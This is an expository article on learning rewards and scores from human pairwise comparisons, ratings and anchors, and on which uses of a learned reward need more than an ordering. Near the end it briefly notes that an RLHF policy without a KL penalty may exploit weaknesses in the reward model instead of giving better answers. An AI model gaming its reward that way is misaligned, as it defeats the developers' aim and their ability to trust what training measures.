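With d features, ordinary least squares has an error of order d/m, because the labels must determine d weights. Comparison Linear Regression uses the labels to determine only one number, so its error from them is of order 1/m. With 50 features, it needs about a fiftieth as many labels for the same error, given enough comparisons. Error-free comparisons of random pairs add an error of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is now the number of comparisons. If the algorithm can choose which pairs to compare, this added error falls to about e^(−n/d). Xu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the 1/m term by more than a constant factor, however many comparisons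 it has.

If a share ν of comparisons is wrong, a squared error of order ν² remains. If the differences between items' features point equally often in every direction, two weight vectors 1.8 degrees apart disagree on about 1 per cent of pairs. An adversary who controls the answers for those pairs can make the wrong vector fit perfectly. The angle between the vectors is proportional to ν, and for small angles the squared error is proportional to the angle squared. This error is much smaller than the √ν in the bound for general functions, but the result requires the function to be linear. The theory also assumes that the features are independent and have equal variance and a log-concave distribution, such as a normal or uniform one.

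### Simulations, faces and flats

In their main simulation, Xu and colleagues gave 1,000 training items eight features each, calculated their scores from a nonlinear function with a variance of 1, and used labels with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. With a perfect ranking of all 1,000 items, Ranking-Regression needed only about 50 noisy labels to predict new items nearly as well as a nearest-neighbour method that had all 1,000 exact scores. Most of the remaining error came from differences between each new item and its neighbours, which exact scores would not have reduced.

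The researchers then fixed the number of labels at 100 and added noise to the scores before ranking them. A version of the algorithm that averaged the values of the five most similar items did better than the same nearest-neighbour method without a ranking until the standard deviation of the noise reached about 1, enough to reverse a quarter of all pairs if the scores were normally distributed. A version that used only the single most similar item kept its advantage until the noise reached about 2.5, which would reverse 38 per cent of pairs. This is more tolerance than one would expect from the √ν bound. With only ten labels, the ranking remained useful at even higher noise levels.

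In another simulation with a fixed budget and noise in both comparisons and labels, Ranking-Regression beat methods that spent the whole budget on labels if a label cost at least twice as much as a comparison. In a linear simulation with 50 features and a budget of 50 labels, Comparison Linear Regression beat label-only methods if a label cost at least about five times as much as a comparison, or three times if the method could choose which pairs to compare.

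Xu and colleagues also predicted people's ages from photographs. Their dataset, APPA-REAL, gives each person's true age and the average of about 38 guesses by online workers. A face-recognition network converted each photograph into 128 features. The algorithms learned from the true ages of some people and a ranking of all 4,063 training photographs by guessed age. With fewer than 500 true ages, Ranking-Regression had a lower error than nearest-neighbour methods without the ranking. Its error was still lower when the algorithms were given the true age for every training photograph, perhaps because true age is a noisy guide to how old someone looks. But the researchers built the ranking from averaged numerical guesses, so it was probably more accurate than one built from single comparisons.

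The rental-price experiment used real comparisons from workers, who took about as long to compare two Seattle listings as to price one. Ranking-Regression therefore had no advantage from faster answers, but for the same total working time it still predicted asking prices much better than the best nearest-neighbour method that used only price estimates. The improvement was smaller when the target was the price that workers would estimate. Comparison Linear Regression also beat standard linear methods on both targets. Adding more than about 50 comparisons did not reduce its error further, probably because there were only ten features, and the error then depended mainly on the number of price estimates.

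The workers' estimates set the scale, so their bias carries over to the predictions. On average, the estimates were $25 below the listings' asking prices. A few real asking prices would have helped correct this bias more than many additional estimates.

Comparisons can also help a neural network predict numbers. *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that infers a new item's value by comparing it with many labelled reference items. For example, if a flat seems more expensive than references at $60 and $90 but cheaper than those at $120 and $150, its price is probably between $90 and $120. Ranking-Regression similarly uses labels as fixed points in an ordering.

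### A known distribution of scores

Numbers can fix the scale even if the learner does not know which items they belong to. For example, a tax office might publish a list of incomes without names. *Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data* (Xu, Honda and colleagues, 2019) studies how to predict such values from people's features, using the anonymous list and comparisons showing which of two people earns more.

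The simplest method is quantile matching. The learner ranks the people and gives the highest income to the person at the top, the second-highest to the next person, and so on. Without noise, this recovers every income exactly. A ranking identifies scores only up to a monotone transformation, but any monotone transformation that changes the scores also changes their distribution, so only one set of scores fits both the ranking and the list of incomes.

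This argument fails when incomes are noisy, because the published incomes vary more than the expected incomes the learner wants to predict. Suppose people's expected incomes, given their features, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000, and luck adds independent variation with the same standard deviation. Actual incomes then have a standard deviation of about $14,100. Even if the learner ranks everyone's expected income correctly, quantile matching will stretch the predictions by 41 per cent. If someone's expected income is $20,000 above average, the prediction will be about $28,300 above average, and a longer list of incomes will not correct the error.

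Xu, Honda and colleagues avoid matching individuals. They want a prediction rule h with a small mean squared error, which is

E[Y²] − 2E[Y·h(X)] + E[h(X)²],

where X stands for a person's features and Y for their income. The first term depends only on the list of incomes, and the third depends only on the features. The middle term is the difficult one because it depends on which income belongs to which person.

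If Y has a uniform distribution, comparisons determine this term exactly. Suppose Y is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Someone with Y = 0.8 then earns more than 80 per cent of people and wins a random comparison with probability 0.8. People therefore appear among the winners in proportion to their incomes, and the average of h(X) over winners is 2E[Y·h(X)], twice the missing term. For a uniform distribution between a and b, the missing term is b/2 times the winners' average plus a/2 times the losers' average. The learner can then approach the best rule in the class it considers as the data increase, even though Y is noisy.

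A percentile, such as an applicant's position in the population by credit score, is a natural example of a uniform target. But a percentile is only a rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method recovers the scale most easily when the scale contains little information beyond the order.

For other distributions, Xu, Honda and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind may not determine the expected values. Their counterexample can be illustrated with two towns, each made up of two equal-sized groups, A and B. Incomes are spread evenly within each band in the table.

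| | $0 to $10,000 | $10,000 to $20,000 | $30,000 to $40,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town, A and B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $18,333 |
| Second town, A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $17,500 |
| Second town, B | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 | $19,167 |

Both towns have the same overall distribution of incomes, and in each town a random person from A earns more than a random person from B exactly half the time. The learner therefore sees the same data in both towns, but the groups' averages are equal in the first and differ in the second. The empty band between $20,000 and $30,000 makes this possible. Group B's extra high incomes raise its average by more than its extra low incomes lower it, but the two effects cancel in comparisons.

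The paper offers two approximate methods. Risk approximation uses the weighted averages of winners and losers that come closest to the missing term, and its remaining error depends on how far the distribution is from uniform. Target transformation predicts each person's expected percentile, then converts it into an income using the known distribution. Its error bound includes a term proportional to (σP/p)², where σ is the largest possible noise and P and p are the highest and lowest densities of the distribution. The term is zero when there is no noise.

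Xu, Honda and colleagues tested both methods on nine standard datasets, with 5,000 comparisons generated from the recorded values. The table gives the mean squared errors for four of them. Only ordinary linear regression used data that matched each value to its item.

| Dataset | Linear regression | Quantile matching | Risk approximation | Target transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 24.5 | 110.3 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
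| Concrete | 109.5 | 322.9 | 111.7 | 139.1 |
| Power plant | 20.6 | 372.2 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| Red wine | 0.412 | 1.28 | 0.442 | 0.466 |

Both new methods came close to ordinary regression on most datasets, although the theory does not guarantee this. The comparison with quantile matching is less informative. House values in the housing data have a variance of about 85, so predicting the average for every house would have beaten quantile matching's error of 110. This suggests that the ranking program it relied on had failed, since noise alone would not usually make quantile matching this inaccurate. The comparisons between items were free of human error, and the housing data had about 12 of them for each training item.

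The main obstacle for chatbot answers is that nobody has an anonymous list of true quality scores. A developer could assume a distribution, such as uniform or normal, but the gaps between the resulting scores would depend on that assumption.

### Two absolute judgements per response

People can also help fix the scale without giving precise numbers, by judging whether each answer meets a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), uses two such standards, called anchors, to train a reward model that represents disagreement between people.

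Their model is Thurstone's, except that the spread can differ between answers. People's rewards for an answer are normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s, so the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

The additional flexibility makes the scale harder to identify. Fang and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every mean, or if we multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, people choose the better answer 92 per cent of the time whether the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, or the means differ by 20 and both standard deviations are 10. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the second ambiguity only by fixing the amount of noise in advance. If people compare only answers to the same prompt,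 the constant and the multiplier could also differ between prompts.

Anchors remove these ambiguities. Let τ₁ be the threshold for an acceptable answer and τ₂ the higher threshold for a good one. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a person's reward for an answer reaches each threshold, the model implies that

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).

These are two equations with two unknowns. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the values at which the normal curve equals q₁ and q₂, the solution is

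s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of people find an answer acceptable and 50 per cent find it good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If 69 per cent find another answer acceptable and 50 per cent find it good, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0. Its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2, which means opinions on it are more divided.

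One threshold would not be enough, because a low pass rate could result from a low mean or, if the mean is just below the threshold, from a small spread. The solution also assumes that rewards are normally distributed. The numbers 0 and 1 are a choice of units, so the anchors do not determine what a unit of reward is worth in lives or dollars. But they do put answers to different prompts on a common scale, as long as people apply the same standards to all prompts. If people accept weaker answers to poetry requests than to medical questions, the model will give the poetry answers rewards that are too high relative to the medical ones.

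Most datasets have too few judgements of each answer to estimate q₁ and q₂ separately. Fang and colleagues instead fit smooth functions for the mean and spread to all the comparisons and anchor labels together. They prove that the combined error in the two functions falls at a rate of n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller of the two datasets, d is the number of features and α measures how smooth the functions are. When there are fewer anchor labels than comparisons, adding more comparisons therefore does not improve this bound. With Ranking-Regression, by contrast, a large ranked dataset greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

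In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the model with anchors recovered both. It also performed better than the same model without anchors when up to 40 per cent of the anchor labels were wrong.

The tests on real data used four preference datasets in which several people or AI judges had compared each pair of answers. These datasets had no anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated labels from scores given to each answer by either Skywork, an existing reward model, or one of two DeepSeek language models. They set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. They then trained small Llama models as reward models and measured how often each one ordered a pair of answers correctly.

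After training on MultiPref, one of the datasets, the 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model ordered 71.7 per cent of pairs correctly on the RewardBench benchmark. The model with learned variances but no anchors scored 73.2 per cent, and the three versions with anchors scored between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3 per cent, and two of the versions with anchors did worse, at 56.3 and 58.2 per cent. A smaller model kept most of the RewardBench gains when trained with only half of the anchor labels.

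These improvements may come from the extra information in the anchor labels rather than from identifying the scale. The labels contain the opinions of other AI models, which the standard reward models lacked and which could improve the accuracy of any model trained on them. A better test would give a Bradley-Terry model the same AI scores in another form. The labels also differ from those in the theorem, which come from the same distribution of personal rewards as the choices. Each AI scorer gave an answer only one score, which cannot show how much people disagree about that answer.

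Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several chatbot answers and to train chatbot policies by reinforcement learning. The anchored models picked answers that scored higher on another reward model, UltraRM-13b, and subtracting a penalty for high variance improved the choices further. During training, scores held up well for policies that used the anchored models, but soon fell for those that used the variance model without anchors or a Bradley-Terry model that had learned only from majority votes.

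## Accuracy of human comparisons and human ratings

Developers who collect only comparisons give up direct information about the scale, usually on the grounds that people compare more reliably than they rate. "More reliably" could mean that a comparison is less likely to be wrong, that it takes less time, or that it doesn't depend on how generously someone rates. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

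### Errors and time per answer

In the rental data that Xu and colleagues collected, workers who compared two listings directly contradicted the real asking prices 31.3 per cent of the time. The researchers also derived comparisons from workers' price estimates by taking one estimate for each of two listings and treating the listing with the higher estimate as the more expensive. These derived comparisons were wrong 41.3 per cent of the time. The two estimates could come from different workers, so some of the gap may reflect differences between workers' ideas of what flats cost.

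Xu and colleagues also measured how often answers about a pair differed from the majority answer, and found 16.4 per cent for direct comparisons and 29.5 per cent for implied orders. These figures are hard to compare because only two workers compared each pair directly, whereas five estimates per listing can produce 25 implied orders. Two answers can only agree or split evenly, so the measure understates disagreement. If 30 per cent of all workers would pick the cheaper listing, the average disagreement will be 21 per cent with two workers and 30 per cent with a large group. If workers answer independently, the 16.4 per cent could correspond to anything from about 21 to 33 per cent in a large group, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. The error rates are better evidence because they do not have this problem.

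A comparison took 64 seconds on average and a price estimate took 63. A comparison covers two listings, but a learner can reuse an estimate in every pair that includes that listing. Estimating the price of each of the 357 training listings once would take about six hours and imply an order for all 63,546 pairs, while comparing every pair directly would take more than 1,100 hours. However, the implied orders would be less accurate than direct comparisons, and a single bad estimate would misplace a listing in many pairs.

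*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports seven experiments on Mechanical Turk. In each, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare items or to give each item a number. They converted the numbers into orders by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error in orders implied by numbers | Time to compare | Time to give numbers |
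|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Numbers of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Quality of product tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

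Search results and tag-lines have no correct answers, so for these two tasks the "error" is the rate at which workers' answers disagreed.

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. The differences for circles and piano notes are probably too large to be due to chance, but with about 50 workers per format, chance could easily explain the two-point differences for spelling and tag-lines. An earlier version of the paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), reported fewer errors from comparing in all seven tasks. It also reported an error rate of 46 per cent for comparisons of distances inferred from numerical answers, which the later version gives as 20 per cent.

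The table gives the time for a whole task. The comparison version presented the same questions in pairs, so workers making comparisons probably gave about half as many answers. If so, judging the ages of ten people took about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per estimate. As with the rental listings, comparing would then be faster per item but hardly any faster per answer.

### When comparing beats scoring

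A lower error rate does not settle which format to use, because an accurate number contains more information than an accurate comparison. To weigh one against the other, Shah and colleagues consider d items and n answers, spread evenly over the items or pairs. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of σ_c, the average of an item's n/d scores has a mean squared error of

σ_c²·d/n.

In Thurstone's model of comparisons, a person perceives the difference between two items with an error of standard deviation σ. The smallest error that any method can guarantee then lies between b₁σ²·d/n and b₂σ²·d/n, where b₁ and b₂ depend on σ and the range of the scores. Comparing is therefore better if b₂σ² < σ_c², and scoring is better if b₁σ² > σ_c².

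The numbers of items and answers cancel out of both conditions, so the choice depends only on the noise and the range of the scores. In the 2014 version, Shah and colleagues therefore suggest trying both formats on a few items with known answers, estimating the noise in each, and then choosing.

The two conditions leave a large gap, and most real tasks probably fall within it. With the constants in the 2014 version, σ_c must be at least nine times σ for the theorem to guarantee that comparing is better, and less than about a seventieth of σ for it to guarantee that scoring is better.

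When items' scores are close together relative to the noise and there are many answers, the mean squared error from comparisons is about (π/4)σ²·d/n, so comparing is more accurate than scoring if σ is less than about 1.13σ_c. If people compare two items by privately scoring each and subtracting, the errors in the two scores combine to make σ equal to √2·σ_c, or about 1.41σ_c, and scoring is more accurate. Comparing is therefore worthwhile only if people perceive a difference with at least 20 per cent less noise than they would get by subtracting two scores. The noise must be lower still if the gaps are large, because comparisons measure large gaps poorly. The calculation assumes that the learner knows σ and the shape of the noise.

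Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers in each format. For spelling mistakes, the mean squared errors were almost equal, at 0.358 for comparing and 0.350 for scoring. For piano notes, they were 0.444 and 0.508, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. Comparing recovered the order better. On a scale where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation to it, comparisons reached 0.28 for spelling and 0.51 for piano notes, while scores reached 0.13 and 0.30.

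Comparing also halved the mean squared error for distances between cities, but this result may depend on data that the researchers later corrected. The error rate for distances implied by numbers fell from 46 per cent in the first version of the paper to 20 per cent in the second, yet the result for mean squared error is the same in both.

### Differences in how people use a scale

Two people who agree about every item can still give different ratings, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. If each person's ratings are a monotone transformation of the latent scores, both people put the items in the same order.

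People vary a lot in how they use rating scales. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected experts' aesthetic judgements as both ratings and comparisons. On a five-point scale, each expert's average rating fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of an expert's ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Rankings derived from an expert's comparisons were closer to the group's consensus (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than those derived from ratings (0.71 to 0.87). However, experts also differed in how often they declared ties when comparing. Some never did, while others did so in up to a quarter of pairs, and experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

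One way to correct for differences between people's rating scales is to subtract each person's average rating. This works only if the scales differ by a constant, and it needs several ratings from each person. A more cautious approach is to keep only the order in which each person put the items. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that the numbers can be useful beyond this order even when we don't know how people's scales differ, contrary to what many researchers have assumed.

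In the simplest case, two reviewers each review one paper chosen at random from P and Q, and P is the better paper. The strict reviewer would give P a score of 0.4 and Q a score of 0.2, and the lenient reviewer would give them 0.9 and 0.8. Neither reviewer has compared the two papers, so a method that uses only rankings is no better than a random guess. Picking the paper with the higher score is no better either, because the lenient reviewer always gives the higher score and reviews P only half the time.

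Wang and Shah's method also picks the higher-scoring paper, but only with probability

(1 + w(t))/2,

where t is the gap between the two scores. The function w can be any strictly increasing function that starts at 0 or above and stays below 1, such as w(t) = t/(1 + t). The method is therefore more likely to trust a large gap than a small one.

| Paper given to the lenient reviewer | Score of P | Score of Q | Chance of picking P |
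|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 71% |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.8 | 36% |

Each assignment is equally likely, so the method is right 53 per cent of the time.

To see why it always beats guessing, let f and g be the functions that turn the papers' true values, p and q, into the two reviewers' scores. P's lead over Q is f(p) − g(q) under one assignment and g(p) − f(q) under the other. These leads add up to

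[f(p) − f(q)] + [g(p) − g(q)],

which is positive because both reviewers would give the better paper a higher score. In the example, the leads are 0.7 and −0.4, which add up to 0.3. If the worse paper is ahead under one assignment, the better paper must be further ahead under the other, where the method is more likely to trust the scores. Its average chance of being right is therefore above one half, even if an adversary who knows the method chooses f and g.

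The random element is necessary because every fixed rule does no better than guessing for some pairs of reviewers. Always picking the higher score has this problem when one reviewer's scores are all above the other's. Any other fixed rule must sometimes pick the lower score, and it has this problem for some pairs who use identical scales.

If half the reviewers score one item and half score the other, comparing the mean or median scores is not guaranteed to beat guessing, however many reviewers there are. Wang and Shah instead pair each reviewer of the first item with a reviewer of the second, apply their method to each pair, and take a majority vote. They also extend the method to longer lists in which each reviewer scores two items. Their algorithm starts with a ranking that fits every reviewer's order, then uses the scores to decide between some neighbouring items whose order is still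 undecided. If every true ranking is equally likely in advance, this algorithm is more likely to recover the whole ranking than any method that uses only the reviewers' orders.

The guarantee depends on random assignment. If a conference always sent Q to the lenient reviewer, the method in the example would be right only 36 per cent of the time. The guarantee also requires each reviewer's scores to match the order in which that reviewer would rank the items, although Wang and Shah extend the two-paper result to noisy scores. They note that quick crowdsourcing tasks may not meet this requirement and that their method is meant for careful work such as peer review. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the Mechanical Turk experiments, because it compares scores with the rankings those same scores imply, while the experiments compare scores with separate answers to an easier question.

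The improvement can also be small, and when reviewers are well calibrated, the method does worse than always picking the higher score. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, one reviewer added a full point to scores that otherwise ran from 0 to 1. Their method made about 9 per cent fewer errors than guessing, while always picking the higher score was no better than guessing. When both reviewers reported the true values, the method made about 25 per cent fewer errors than guessing, but picking the higher score would have made none.

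### Evidence from AI systems

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had people both rate and compare the same language model answers, and the two formats disagreed in 58 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 59.4 per cent when GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced the human judges. Picking the better answer at random in both formats would produce disagreement only half the time, so tied ratings probably explain part of this result. Two answers may both get 5 out of 7 even though one narrowly wins a direct comparison. The disagreement shows that the formats are not interchangeable, but it does not show which one is more accurate.

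More recent studies have measured the consistency of comparisons alone, with very different results. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed about a pair 71.4 per cent of the time. Agreement was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation but only 0.35 for reports on the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people agreed 95 per cent of the time about which image had the better-matching caption, partly because one caption was often a much better match than the other.

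People do not always repeat their own earlier judgments either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 74 per cent of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59 per cent if they had called it slightly better. Some may have switched to "about the same", which was also an option. The sample is small, but it suggests that comparisons of similar chatbot answers can be much less reliable than comparisons of circles.

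Ratings have been useful for training simulated robots. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes R4, a method that learns a reward function from clips that people have sorted into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". At each step, R4 takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and adjusts the reward function to bring this ranking closer to the order of the classes. It therefore uses the ratings only as ordinal data. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings, R4's solutions are exactly the reward functions under consideration that put the classes in the right order.

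With simulated feedback, R4, which learns from ratings, matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons in all six robot tasks, and achieved higher final rewards in four. Each method received the same number of answers, so R4 required viewing half as many clips. But the simulated ratings contained no human error, and rating a clip on a scale of several classes provides more information than choosing between two clips.

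Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people for 100 ratings each in one or both of two tasks. The participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes and reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. R4 learned better from their ratings than an earlier rating-based method did. The study therefore shows that training can tolerate differences in how people rate, but because nobody compared clips, it does not show whether the same people would have done better by comparing.

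### Using both formats

Ratings and comparisons may be most useful at different stages. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines them in one model by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item. If an item's score is θ and the neutral item's score is θ₀, a positive rating becomes more likely as θ − θ₀ grows. The model estimates θ₀ along with the other scores, so both kinds of answer help place the items on the same scale.

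Fageot and colleagues tested the model on 100 simulated items. When a rating and a comparison used the same amount of the budget, and all items mattered equally, mixing the formats did not improve accuracy, and comparisons alone did slightly better. They then made each comparison use three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and measured accuracy mainly on the best items. They also used the ratings to choose which items to compare, so most comparisons involved strong candidates. In these simulations, a mixture did best. In one case, the correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. It stayed near 0.9 whether comparisons took 10 or 90 per cent of the budget.

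That result required a budget large enough for 1,000 ratings per item. The simulated raters also shared a neutral point, so the test left out the differences between people that make ratings hard to combine. The result supports using cheap ratings to find the strongest candidates and comparisons to separate them, but probably overstates how well this would work with a few real raters.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents an algorithm that picks the best k items from a large pool by deciding when to switch between thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons. For each item, the algorithm estimates the expected loss from wrongly including or excluding it. It then requests the rating or comparison that should reduce the total loss most for its cost. Early on, a random comparison may involve two poor candidates, so ratings are often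 a better use of the budget. Once the likely winners are known, comparing two items near the cut-off becomes more useful.

The algorithm must also avoid unfairly favoring ratings. A rating gives information about the average quality of the whole pool, which makes every item's score less uncertain, but shifting all the scores equally does not change which k items are best. Goldberger and Rudi's measure of loss does not reward learning this average. Their method beat the few existing alternatives in simulations, but neither these simulations nor Fageot and colleagues' tests involved human judges.

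Reading time can matter more than judging time. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to read and one minute to judge. Comparing two new reports then takes 41 minutes, and rating one takes 21. But someone who has just compared two reports can rate both in two more minutes, so a developer who already pays for comparisons of long answers could add ratings at little extra cost.

Comparisons have generally been more accurate than ratings for perceptual judgements, such as area and pitch, and for ordering items on an unfamiliar numerical scale, such as rents. Ratings look more promising for long items and for the first pass through a large pool. Unlike a choice between two options, they can also show that every option is bad. Neither format is clearly more accurate for matters of taste, such as tag-lines. The two formats often disagree about chatbot answers. Testing their accuracy there would require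 answers whose quality researchers could establish independently, such as medical advice with known errors.

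## Which uses of a learned reward need more than an ordering

A developer needs the missing scale only if it could change what the developer does with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a test. Let f(R) be everything a learner could find out from unlimited data if the true reward function were R. Let g(R) be the result the developer wants from the reward, such as the policy that earns the most of it. The data are sufficient for this use if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

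f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The data divide the possible reward functions into groups, and even unlimited data of the same kind cannot distinguish the members of a group from one another. This ambiguity is harmless if all members of a group lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the transformations that turn its members into one another.

If the data fail the test, a learner may still happen to choose a reward function that gives the right result, but the data cannot guarantee this.

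### What comparisons of behaviour leave open

Skalse and colleagues apply the test to agents that act over many steps, such as robots. At each step the agent takes an action and moves to its next state, which may depend partly on chance. Each transition has a reward. A trajectory is an endless sequence of transitions, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward after t steps multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

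People compare the returns of two trajectories or fragments, either without error or with errors that follow a logistic link with a known noise level. The following table shows what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited comparisons.

| Comparisons | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between fragments | Any change to the rewards of impossible transitions |
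| Noisy, between trajectories from starting states | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any change to unreachable transitions |
| Error-free, between fragments | Always multiplication by a positive constant and any change to impossible transitions; in some environments, also other monotone transformations that keep zero at zero |
| Error-free, between trajectories from starting states | At least potential shaping as above, multiplication by a positive constant and any change to unreachable transitions |
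| Error-free, between gambles over such trajectories | Exactly the three changes in the row above |

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s, with zero for states where the task has ended, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The first step of a trajectory then adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do all later ones, leaving −Φ(s₀). If every starting state has the same potential, all returns change by the same amount, so comparisons between them stay the same. Fragments can stop anywhere, so a term for the last state can remain, and comparisons between fragments can reveal the shaping.

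Noisy comparisons of fragments are the most informative because they include comparisons between a single transition and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If people choose the transition 73.1 per cent of the time, and a difference of 1 in return produces that rate, the transition's reward must be 1. This is an idealisation, since it is hard to see how a person would compare a video clip with nothing. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the framework to learners with a wrong model of behaviour, but for learning from an agent's actions rather than from comparisons.

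Error-free comparisons of fragments can sometimes also reveal the relative sizes of rewards, because one fragment may contain a large reward and the other a series of small ones. But if every task ends after one rewarded step, no fragment contains two rewards to add up, so the comparisons show only the order of the rewards and which of them are positive. Much the same is true of a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its whole answer gets one score.

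If the agent will act in the same environment, almost every data source that Skalse and colleagues consider is enough to find an optimal policy. The main exception is error-free comparisons in environments where actions have random results. The guarantee can also fail if the environment changes. For example, if the floor was never wet during training, the comparisons don't constrain the reward for walking across a wet floor.

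### Picking, gambling and training with a penalty

Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, and people always rank C above B and B above A. The scores for A, B and C could be (0, 1.5, 2), (0, 0.5, 2) or many other values.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score. Both sets of scores lead to the same choice from any sample. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for this purpose.

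Decisions involving gambles require more than an ordering. An even gamble between A and C has an expected score of 1 whether B's score is 1.5 or 0.5, but the developer should prefer B in the first case and the gamble in the second.

A language model's policy is a gamble over responses, but if the developer could choose any policy, the order would be enough to find the best one, which would always give response C. The gaps between rewards matter when something prevents the policy from always giving the best response. In RLHF this is usually the penalty for differing from a reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

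The penalty is a constant β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy π and the reference policy π_ref. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, so r(x, y) − β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) must be the same for every response y to prompt x. Rearranging gives the formula in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

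π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The following table applies the formula with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time.

| Scores of A, B, C | Best of several samples | B or the even gamble | Trained policy's probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.5, 2 | C | B | 8%, 35%, 57% |
| 0, 0.5, 2 | C | The gamble | 10%, 16%, 74% |
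| 10, 11.5, 12 | C | B | 8%, 35%, 57% |
| 0, 3, 4 | C | B | 1%, 27%, 72% |

The first two rows have the same order but lead to different policies. Suppose the first row gives the true reward and the developer trains on the second. The resulting policy has a slightly higher true average score than training on the first row would have produced (1.72 compared with 1.67), but it also has a larger penalty (0.35 compared with 0.21). The larger penalty outweighs the gain in score, so the policy is worse by the developer's own measure.

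In the third row, every score is 10 higher. This multiplies every term by e¹⁰, and the factor cancels when we divide by Z(x). It would still cancel if the constant differed from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt produce the same choice probabilities and the same penalised policy. Bradley-Terry choice probabilities therefore pass Skalse and colleagues' test for this use, provided the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

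Doubling the scores, as in the fourth row, has the same effect as halving β. An affine transformation with a multiplier other than 1 therefore changes the penalised policy, although it never changes a choice between gambles. Because the Bradley-Terry unit depends on the judges' noise, more careful judges would move the policy further from the reference.

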